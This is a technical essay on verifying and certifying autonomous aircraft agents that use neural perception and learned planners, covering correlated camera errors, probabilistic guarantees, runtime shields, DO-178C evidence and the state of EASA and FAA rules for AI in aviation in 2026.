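A camera takes many pictures, so one miss hardly matters, but a long run of misses can cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the network has an independent 10% chance of missing each picture, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 0.1¹⁴. If glare instead makes it miss every picture in one encounter in 100, and it misses about 9.1% in the other 99, the average is still 10%, but 14 misses in a row occur in about one encounter in 100.

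| | Independent misses | Glare in 1 encounter in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate per picture | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of 14 misses in a row | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 100 |

Both networks would get the same score in a test on shuffled pictures. A thousand pictures from one foggy approach are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand.

Research on cars supports this concern. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated one car following another. Detecting the car ahead more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) points out that a hazard depends on a sequence of mistakes, but the network handles one frame at a time, so a safety argument has to connect the two. *Contextual Safety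 Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses a cautious safety bound to allow for correlation between observations.

### TaxiNet in the light and in the dark

Darkness in TaxiNet's pictures is a real example of a shared cause of errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network classified heading correctly in 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones.

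They made a separate table of error rates for each condition and modelled taxiing as two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre-line and pointing straight. They counted straying too far from the line as an error.

| Light in the two stretches | Highest possible probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
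| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled pictures | 30.7% |

The pooled model picks the lighting at random at every step. Its 30.7% figure overstates the risk tenfold for a bright day and greatly understates it for a dark one. Separate tables would let an operator see that restricting the system to good light removes most of the risk.

Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for journeys whose conditions nobody knows in advance. Suppose that from any acceptable start, each kind of stretch has an error probability of at most ε, and that without an error it leaves the aircraft in an acceptable condition for the next stretch. Then for k stretches in any order,

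probability of error ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If ε is 1%, ten stretches have a combined probability of at most 9.6%. The rule is proven, but the value of ε comes from the pictures. Someone still has to list the conditions that matter, and within each condition the model again treats successive pictures as independent. Splitting the data by light therefore doesn't account for a dirty lens, which can affect many pictures in a row.

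### Guarantees that depend on data

An airport may look different from the ones in the test pictures. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this with a guarantee that has separate numbers for the data, the system and the new place:

- They put intervals around the measured error rates, so that the model includes the real system with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.
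- A model checker finds the lowest probability of success that these intervals allow.
- Data from the new place give a degree of confidence that the model still applies there.

They tested the method only in simulation. In one task, an agent had to steer to a target whose position it could only estimate. From the farthest starting point, the guaranteed probability of success was 69%. Confidence in the model's validity was 65% to 78% in four unchanged environments and zero in ten strongly altered ones. They left out smaller changes, where an engineer would need the most help, because they could not establish whether the model should still be valid.

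Part of the caution comes from the calculation itself. In a small experiment by Peper and colleagues, halving the width of the map squares raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same system. They also combine the confidence for all squares by taking the median, which stops squares with little data from dominating but could hide a few places where the camera fails completely, such as taxiway junctions.

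*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs with other kinds of evidence. Its main example is a car that brakes automatically, measuring the distance ahead with a radar, a laser and a neural network that reads camera images. The software takes the median of the three readings. If the car ahead is 50 metres away and the radar gives 49, the laser 51 and the network 300, the median is 51. The median is always within the error limit if two of the readings are, so the proof can rely on the radar and laser and needs no assumption about the network.

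The sensor makers guarantee the radar only for cars of a certain width and the laser only in clear air. Engineers can therefore use the proof where both guarantees apply and reserve their simulated tests for rain, snow and narrow vehicles. For both the car and a drone, Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than they got from testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. The combined result is still a probability, and it assumes the makers' guarantees are true. On an aircraft, a camera network is therefore much easier to accept as one of three sensors than as the only one.

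### Blocking actions when perception is uncertain

The agent can also act more cautiously when it is unsure what the camera shows. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a *shield*, a monitor that blocks an action unless it is probably safe in every situation consistent with the evidence.

One of their numerical examples works like this if the question is whether a taxiway is clear. Before the picture, the probability that it is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports "clear". It does so 70% to 90% of the time when the taxiway is clear, and 20% to 40% of the time when it is blocked. In the least favourable case, the probability that the taxiway is really clear is

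(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

In the most favourable case, the probability is 0.87. The shield uses the lower value, so it would let the aircraft proceed if the required probability were 0.5 but stop the aircraft if it were 0.6. In a real system, the required probability would be far higher.

Scarbro and Mangal proved that if the true error rates lie within the intervals, every action the shield allows meets the stated safety level over a limited time horizon. On four test problems, including TaxiNet, the shield and its variants were safer than earlier methods. The version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version that samples possibilities lacks that guarantee.

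Because the method measures error rates separately for each true position, the guarantee still holds if the aircraft visits some positions more often than they appear in the test data. It fails if the error rates change. For example, intervals based on a mixture of bright and dark pictures would surround the average rates, and the rates on a dark night could lie outside them.

### Where learning enters a BDI agent

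A perception network changes what the agent believes but leaves the rest of its program unchanged. Learning can also affect what the agent does with those beliefs. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys this research and sorts it by whether the learned part deals with beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. For an aircraft, a more useful way to sort it is by how much of the proof about the agent still holds once the learned part is added.

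| What the network does | Example | What a proof about the agent can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Forms beliefs | TaxiNet reports "left of the line" | The agent chooses correctly if the report is right |
| Chooses among plans | A network ranks two diversion plans | Any property that holds whichever plan it chooses |
| Writes new plans | A learned planner produces a route | Only what the agent checks before it accepts the plan |

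The middle row is the easiest to verify. A Gwendolen agent normally takes the first plan that applies. If a network chooses instead, AJPF can treat its choice as another uncertain input and try every applicable plan. The network can then keep learning in flight without affecting the proof, because the proof covers every choice it could make. Izzo and colleagues did something similar when they calculated their mine-searching vessel's chance of success under the least favourable choice of plans. The drawback is that every available plan must be acceptable, even one the network would almost never pick.

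The survey describes the field but does not test the systems it lists. Agiollo and Omicini criticise what they call "eliminativism", in which developers stop using concepts such as beliefs and goals because a learned model seems to work without them. They also include language-model agents that store their view of the world as text, and they treat that text as a kind of belief. Such an agent would be difficult to check with AJPF, because a plan that waits for the belief `intruder` does not start when a text says that another aircraft seems close.

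### A drone that calls a learned planner

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic RL Planning into a BDI-based Autonomous UAV Framework*, describe a drone whose BDI agent asks a learned planner for help. In their scenario, the camera detects a target and a threat at the same time. The agent has a plan for this "complex situation", which proceeds as follows:

1. The drone flies a search pattern over a square of 3 by 3 kilometres and records the targets and threats it finds.
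2. Software turns this map into a planning problem in PDDL, a standard language that describes each possible action by its conditions and effects.
3. A neural network trained by trial and error solves the problem.
4. The agent retrieves the solution and flies the new route.

The network trained on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with rewards for reaching the target and penalties for meeting threats. It worked equally well on a 25 by 25 grid. In one example from a simulation that runs the drone's full software, the new route was about 75% shorter than the alternative.

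The simulation shows that the agent and the planner work together. It does not prove that the routes avoid threats, because a penalty in training discourages mistakes but does not rule them out. The 75% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the alternative was to fly another standard search pattern over an area the drone had just mapped. A fairer comparison would have been an ordinary route-finding program with the same map, which might have done as well as the network. Flight tests are still to come.

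Using PDDL is more promising for safety. Each step of the route is a readable symbol with stated conditions, so a simple program could check the whole route before the agent flies it. Jeon and colleagues describe no such check, although it would be much easier than verifying the network.

### Contracts around learned parts

*Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) specifies contracts for almost every component that learns. The lowest of the architecture's three levels adapts each drone's controller, the middle level coordinates groups, and the top level uses BDI reasoning to choose a strategy. The main theorem is that if all 22 contracts hold, the swarm keeps properties such as safety and staying within its resource budget.

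Designers can build some of these contracts into the software. The program always tests for an emergency before it continues with the mission, and a filter gives every unsafe action a probability of zero. An engineer can check both without understanding the network. But the filter needs a correct list of the actions that are unsafe in the current situation, and that list depends on perception.

Other contracts assume the properties engineers would most like to prove. One limits how far the swarm's beliefs may differ from reality, and another requires the swarm to adapt to each new situation in no more steps, on average, than it needed for the last. Bychkov's analysis is theoretical, with no experiments to measure whether any real system meets these requirements.

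One safety contract also looks weaker than the paper suggests. It freezes the connections in the controller that produce emergency responses, so that learning cannot change them. But the signals reaching those connections can still change if learning alters earlier connections. To keep the emergency responses unchanged, the designers would have to isolate the whole pathway from the sensor to the command.

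### Language models that propose plans

A language model could suggest a plan when the agent has none left, for example after an unusual combination of failures. *GURU* would let a language model help people express what they want and review evidence, but argues that it should have no part in automating important safety decisions. In the system the paper describes, learned components propose actions, rules can veto them, and a validated physical model or algorithm makes the decision. The paper accepts a model's confidence in its own output as useful evidence, but not as a replacement for an independent check, because that confidence is subject to the model's own blind spots.

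They also cite a 2024 analysis that found language models unreliable as planners when a plan has to be correct. Models have improved greatly since then, so the analysis is weak evidence of how often a current one would fail. The argument about blind spots is the better reason for an independent check, because it doesn't depend on the failure rate.

Suppose an aircraft's engine fails and a language model recommends a runway. The agent could ask other software whether the aircraft can glide that far and whether the runway is open. For any route r, the property to prove would be

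□(A enact(r) ⇒ (B reachable(r) ∧ B open(r)))

AJPF's environment model could let the language model propose any available route at any time, including absurd ones. The proof would then hold however badly the language model performed, even after it was updated.

The checks still cover only what the engineers thought of. If the model diagnosed an engine failure when the pilot or the agent could have restored power by switching fuel tanks, a landing plan could pass every check and still be the wrong decision. The language model also should not assess its own plan. Ethan, the emergency-landing prototype, ranks plans by the principles they might violate, and a model that wrote both a plan and its labels could mislabel a dangerous field as empty. If the model advises a human pilot instead, the pilot has to do these checks, possibly within seconds.

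*GURU* provides some evidence that the division of work is useful. On unfamiliar aircraft shapes, its workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%, over 100 cases. It has also coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Neither experiment tested a language model's advice in a flight emergency.

### What should keep a learned part in check

The case for having learned components work under a verified agent or fixed rules is strongest in planning. Finding a good route may take a large network, but checking that the route avoids closed airspace takes only a map and some geometry. The check offers much less protection if the map, or the agent's belief about its position, comes from another network.

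Others would have a monitor check the learned part, as in the Simplex architecture, but the monitor would need its own sensors. TaxiNet's guard checks the same picture the network uses, so both could fail on a clear picture of the wrong taxiway. A satellite position or a signal from the ground would be a more independent check.

Vin and colleagues accept statistical evidence where proof is impossible, and point out that safety arguments in civil aviation already include tests and manufacturers' specifications. But collecting enough data is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a network misses at most one intruder in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, and about three billion to show that it misses at most one in a billion. If they retrain the network, they have to collect much of that evidence again.

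A verified agent can check a learned plan before using it, so engineers can prove important properties without trusting the planner. But without another sensor, the agent has nothing to check a perception network's output against, so engineers will have to measure the network's accuracy, counting separate encounters rather than frames and grouping them by light, weather and place.

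## Presenting the evidence to an aviation regulator

Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body determines whether a system conforms to regulations. A proof about an agent therefore helps the manufacturer only if the regulations accept proofs as evidence. The standards for conventional flight software accept them, but an agent checked with AJPF would have trouble meeting their conditions. Regulators are still writing the equivalent standards for learned components.

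### Failure rates, requirements and coverage

Engineers first list how each of the aircraft's functions could fail and classify every failure by its worst effect. For large aeroplanes, failures with worse effects must be less likely, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Engineers then assign the software a level from A to E under DO-178C, the main standard for flight software in the US and Europe.

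| Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
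| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No effect on safety | – | E | 0 | No requirement |

The probabilities apply to the aircraft's functions, and nobody calculates one for the software because it doesn't fail at random as a worn part does. A programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Level A therefore means that the developers worked with the greatest rigour, not that anyone has measured a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

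An agent that could steer into another aircraft would normally need Level A. The agent may qualify for a lower level if an independent monitor and backup controller, such as those covered by ASTM F3269, can prevent the collision. The backup then has to meet a high level.

Much of DO-178C concerns *traceability*, the links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the taxiing rule, the chain might be:

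1. System requirement: the aircraft must not taxi without permission.
2. High-level software requirement: the Executive must not command taxiing until it has received clearance.
3. Low-level requirement: every plan that commands taxiing must have `B taxiClearance` in its guard.
4. Code: the plans themselves.
5. Tests: request taxiing with clearance and without it.

Engineers also follow the chain backwards. If a plan has no requirement above it, they must find out why it is there.

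*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the aircraft may taxi only with clearance and enough fuel. Three tests are enough:

| Clearance | Enough fuel | Taxi? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

For ten conditions joined by "and", testing eleven of the 1,024 possible combinations can meet the coverage requirement. That makes the method practical but leaves most combinations untested. Measuring coverage also can't reveal missing code. VEC123's fuel fault was a missing deletion, so tests could have covered every line of the faulty program without exposing it.

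### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011, allows developers to use mathematical proof in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact meaning, and the developers must justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, which means it never classifies a property as true when it might be false.

A proof can show that requirements are consistent with each other, or that code satisfies them. It can also replace tests of the compiled program if the developers show that what they proved about the source code is still true after compilation. Some tests on the aircraft's computer are still required, because a proof about a program doesn't establish that the processor runs it fast enough or that the sensors are connected correctly.

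Structural coverage makes little sense for a proof that already considers every execution. Where proof replaces testing, DO-333 requires developers to show instead that:

- the proof covers each requirement completely
- the set of requirements is itself complete
- the code contains no unintended flow of data
- the code contains nothing that serves no requirement

The second item is the most demanding for an agent, since AJPF tests only the formulas it is given.

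### What an AJPF proof could contribute

| Objective | Possible contribution | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are consistent | A failed check can reveal two rules that conflict | A judgement about which rule should win |
| The agent's program meets its requirements | AJPF explores every execution that the environment model allows | Evidence that the model is complete; deadlines |
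| The program tolerates abnormal inputs | The model can supply missing or contradictory reports | Inputs that the engineers never included |
| The compiled program meets its requirements | AJPF runs the compiled interpreter and the agent together | Evidence that the aircraft's Java virtual machine behaves like the one in the checker |
| All code serves a requirement | Engineers could record which plans never ran | An explanation for each unused plan |
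| The software works on the aircraft's computer | None | Tests of timing, memory and connections |

The interpreter is a bigger obstacle than the agent. It runs on board the aircraft, so it would have to meet every objective at the agent's level. Ordinary code coverage would also be misleading, because the same Java code processes every plan. Tests that ran only a few plans could cover nearly all of the interpreter without ever running the plan for an engine failure. Engineers would have to measure coverage of the agent's plans separately.

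Java makes the agent's response time hard to guarantee, because an ordinary Java virtual machine frees unused memory at moments the programmer doesn't choose. Another supplement, DO-332, covers object-oriented languages such as Java and adds objectives for memory management. Engineers could instead translate the finished agent into a simpler language, but they would then have to verify the translation.

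The regulator also needs evidence that the checker, AJPF, is reliable. DO-330 defines five levels of tool qualification, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that writes flight code for Level A software needs TQL-1 because it could introduce a mistake into that code. AJPF can only miss a mistake, so it would normally need TQL-5. At Levels A and B, it would need TQL-4 if the developers also used its results to justify skipping other kinds of verification.

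A research tool can realistically meet TQL-5. The manufacturer would have to define what AJPF must detect and then show that AJPF detects it. The error planted in 2011 could be one test, alongside many others for other kinds of fault. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool works and how its developers verified it, which is harder to assemble years after researchers wrote the tool.

None of this shows that the manufacturer chose the right rules. DO-178C starts from the system requirements, which engineers have to validate separately. Developers may also add exceptions to the rules, such as turning left when an approaching aircraft banks left. If an exception doesn't follow directly from a higher requirement, it counts as a *derived requirement*, and the developers must submit it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. This brings the exception to a reviewer's attention,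 but the reviewer may not know enough about flying to judge it.

A manufacturer today would therefore do best to present an AJPF proof alongside conventional tests. Attempting the proof could still save work, because faults are easier to fix when a counterexample reveals them early, but the manufacturer is unlikely to be able to drop the tests until the interpreter and the checker have been through this process.

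### The 2020 framework

DO-178C has no special category for software that takes over a pilot's judgement. Fisher and colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2020 by dividing an autonomous system into three layers: reactions, rules and principles. They break down the task of certification in the same way. For an aircraft like VEC123, the layers and suitable evidence would be:

| Layer | Example | Evidence |
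|---|---|---|
| Reactions | The flight control system holds a heading | Control theory, simulation and physical tests |
| Rules | The agent gives way to an aircraft approaching head-on | Model checking against formal versions of the rules |
| Principles | With no lawful landing site, the agent protects people before property | A proof that the agent follows its ranking, and agreement from outside the company that the ranking is acceptable |

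This division lets a regulator keep its existing methods for the autopilot and focus new ones on the decisions a pilot used to make. It also prevents a manufacturer from presenting a good proof about one layer as evidence for all three.

The framework separates a system's *level* of autonomy, meaning how little it depends on a human, from its *scope*, meaning how much it can do. The levels run from no autonomy to full autonomy. Under partial autonomy, the operator must watch constantly and be ready to intervene at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond to a request to intervene. High autonomy requires no operator within certain limits, and full autonomy never requires one. Each step up moves a duty from the operator to the software, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the software can perform it.

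A manufacturer can sometimes reach a higher level of autonomy by limiting where and when the aircraft flies. A cargo aircraft that flies only between two quiet airfields in good weather might be safe without an operator much sooner than one that can fly anywhere.

The top layer is the least developed. Fisher and colleagues leave what makes a decision good outside the scope of their paper. Laws also differ on whether a principle may override a rule. Fisher and colleagues report that German law at the time did not allow a driver to exceed the speed limit even to save a life, while US law lets a pilot depart from the operating rules in an emergency. A proof that the agent follows its principles would help under the US law but could be evidence of a planned offence under the German one.

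They also acknowledge that engineers cannot yet turn written standards into specifications that a tool can check automatically. Language models have reduced this problem since 2020 but have not solved it.

### Why learned components fit badly

Traceability is the first thing to fail. An engineer can require TaxiNet to estimate the aircraft's position to within a metre, but only the training pictures specify what a centre-line looks like, and a review of the written requirements won't find gaps in the training set. The engineer also can't trace "recognise the centre-line" to a line of code or a single weight in the network.

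Test coverage is also weak evidence for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all of its units to some degree. A test with one picture of a dry taxiway at noon could therefore meet the coverage requirement for Level A and show almost nothing about how the network behaves at dusk.

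People sometimes cite non-determinism as a reason for treating networks differently, but it is a worse reason, because a network whose weights are fixed can give the same answer every time it gets the same picture on the same computer. The working group page from EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, reply that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and they are right about networks with fixed weights. Such networks are difficult because nobody knows in advance which pictures will produce a wrong answer.

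EASA's answer is *learning assurance*. The developers still write requirements and test the finished system, but they add a second cycle of work for the data and the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they must show that:

- the data are accurate, complete and suited to the conditions in which the aircraft will operate
- the network performs well on separate data that it did not learn from
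- its performance on new inputs stays within a stated bound
- moving it from the training computer to the aircraft has not degraded it

They must also record how they produced each version of the network, so that an investigator can trace a fault back to the data.

The declared operating conditions partly replace the missing links to code, because engineers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least establish that the input was of a kind the network was built for. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes to meet them. The bound on performance is a particular problem because its reliability depends on how closely the test data match real flights, as TaxiNet's results in the dark showed.

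### The rules in December 2026

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September | Supervised and unsupervised learning; systems that assist or work with people |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August; not binding | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
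| SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Aircraft systems that use machine learning |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published 2024; a strategy, not a rule | Begins with networks that stop learning before use, in less critical functions |
| FAA rule for drones beyond visual line of sight, Part 108 | Final version under government review since 10 July 2026; due 7 December | Routine drone flights at or below 400 feet |

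In Europe, EASA started with general guidance and is now turning it into rules. It sorts AI systems by their relationship with the user. Level 1 systems support a person's decisions, Level 2 systems make some decisions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention (EASA, 2026). Level 0 covers AI that only gathers and analyses information.

The proposed specifications would implement the EU's AI Act in aviation. They go only as far as Level 2, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they leave reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) says a second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. Only the concept paper explores Level 3, where the human may be "either remotely present,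 or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026).

While a remote pilot supervises the agent and can override it, the aircraft resembles a Level 2 system. If the radio link fails, nobody can override the agent, and it is then operating at Level 3. Evidence that relies on human oversight would not cover this period, when the aircraft depends most on the agent.

EASA can approve individual projects before the final rules are issued, under special conditions based on its guidance. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in components that need Level A or B. This would exclude a camera network that was an aircraft's only means of detecting traffic, because missing another aircraft could cause a collision.

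It is also unclear whether EASA would treat a BDI agent as AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the new concept paper, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, in which a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from stored knowledge, from ordinary programs whose rules people wrote by hand and can trace. A Gwendolen agent resembles both, because engineers write every plan but the interpreter works out during the flight which plan applies. If EASA classed it as symbolic AI, an agent that fits DO-178C fairly well could have to wait for the same future rules as a system that fits it badly. A manufacturer should settle this with EASA before starting to build.

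EASA's approach to tools is more helpful. In its September paper, the agency says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. A language model that drafts formulas for an expert to check could be exempt. A network verifier that reports "property holds" could be exempt only if it also supplied a proof for a separate program to check.

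SAE International, a US standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019, which first documented why existing standards were not enough. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish their machine learning standard in June 2026. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft that month, and the target has since slipped to the end of December. Until it is published, applicants have no finished industry standard for machine learning and must agree on the evidence with the regulator case by case.

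In the United States, the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and puts learned AI first. The FAA also warns against personifying AI, because the people who design a system must remain accountable for it.

An early case involved a neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot may ignore the recommendation, so the function needs only Level D. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data. The FAA and the company then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper.

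This is a sensible way to find out what evidence works. Years of good altitude advice would show that the development process can produce a reliable network for one simple task, but would provide little evidence about whether a camera network detects other aircraft. The FAA would still need a separate argument before it allowed learning in a Level A function.

Part 108 could change what an agent has to obey, although it is not a rule about AI. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that the August 2025 proposal would confine flights to approved areas and require drones to take off from controlled sites. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the proposal would also require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. Exceptions apply near airports,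 in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on the right-of-way provision in January, and the final rule had not appeared as of 3 December.

An engineer could formalise the new priority as an exemption for the drone:

□((B intruder ∧ B broadcasting) ⇒ ◇A giveWay)

An agent could satisfy this formula while holding its course towards every aircraft that doesn't broadcast. Those are the aircraft it is least likely to detect, and their pilots may not see a small drone in time to give way. A legal right of way settles who should move first, but the agent should still have a separate requirement to avoid any aircraft that fails to move, whatever the final rule says.

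### Three meanings of "the same standard"

Almost everyone agrees that software should meet the same standard as the rest of aviation, but they can mean three different things by this. A single example can distinguish them.

Suppose an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 100,000 flight hours, and any failure to see it causes a collision. A human pilot misses one such aircraft in 100, and a camera network misses one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is real:

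| | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Human pilot | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Camera network | 1 in 100 million hours |
| Target for a catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion hours |

The network's miss rate is a tenth of the pilot's but ten times the target. If the standard is traceable requirements and proof, the network fails regardless of its miss rate.

The argument for demanding **the same method** is that it can show why a system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues observe that a car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit in memory or because it has judged speeding to be the safest option, and a regulator should care which. The regulator can find out from an agent's beliefs and plans, but not from a miss rate. The argument against is that traceability and coverage are only a means of finding mistakes. If a regulator insisted on them for a neural network, the applicant would either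 refuse or report a meaningless 100% coverage. The regulator might also keep out a system that would have saved lives.

Demanding **the same level of risk** avoids this by judging results, which are what passengers and people on the ground care about. EASA takes this position, saying that AI cannot lower safety expectations but allowing different evidence for it. However, the level of risk is hard to measure. By the same arithmetic as for missed intruders, a target of one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. Conventional software has never passed such a test either, so it would be unfair to require one only of networks. But experience with DO-178C gives regulators some reason to trust its indirect evidence, and learning assurance has no comparable record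 yet.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes in its concept paper that risk assessments count the accidents a system would prevent as well as those it might cause. A system with a clear net benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. This is reasonable for an emergency system such as Autoland but riskier for routine flight, because the software would certainly be checked less rigorously in return for a benefit that is only predicted.

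Requiring the software to match a human pilot has a basis in law and common sense. Regulators license pilots after training and examinations, without proving anything about how their brains work, and UK guidance once called for unmanned aircraft to match manned ones. A flight test for software could assess judgement that no formula captures. However, an examiner who watches a student handle one engine failure can assume that the student will cope with a slightly different one, but cannot assume this of a neural network. A fault in a network also affects every aircraft that carries it, possibly at the same time, whereas a pilot's bad habit affects only the flights that pilot makes. Accident records also make pilots look easier to match than they are, because they count the pilots who failed but often miss those who prevented a crash.

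The risk standard is the best of the three for the aircraft as a whole, because only it directly concerns harm. It allows the evidence to differ from part to part. In the example, an independent second sensor that detected nine of every ten aircraft that the camera missed would bring the collision rate down to the target. The regulator would then need statistics for both sensors, evidence that they do not fail together, and a proof that the agent responds to either. Pilots would be most useful for judging the agent's rules and exceptions, where the question is what a competent person would have done.
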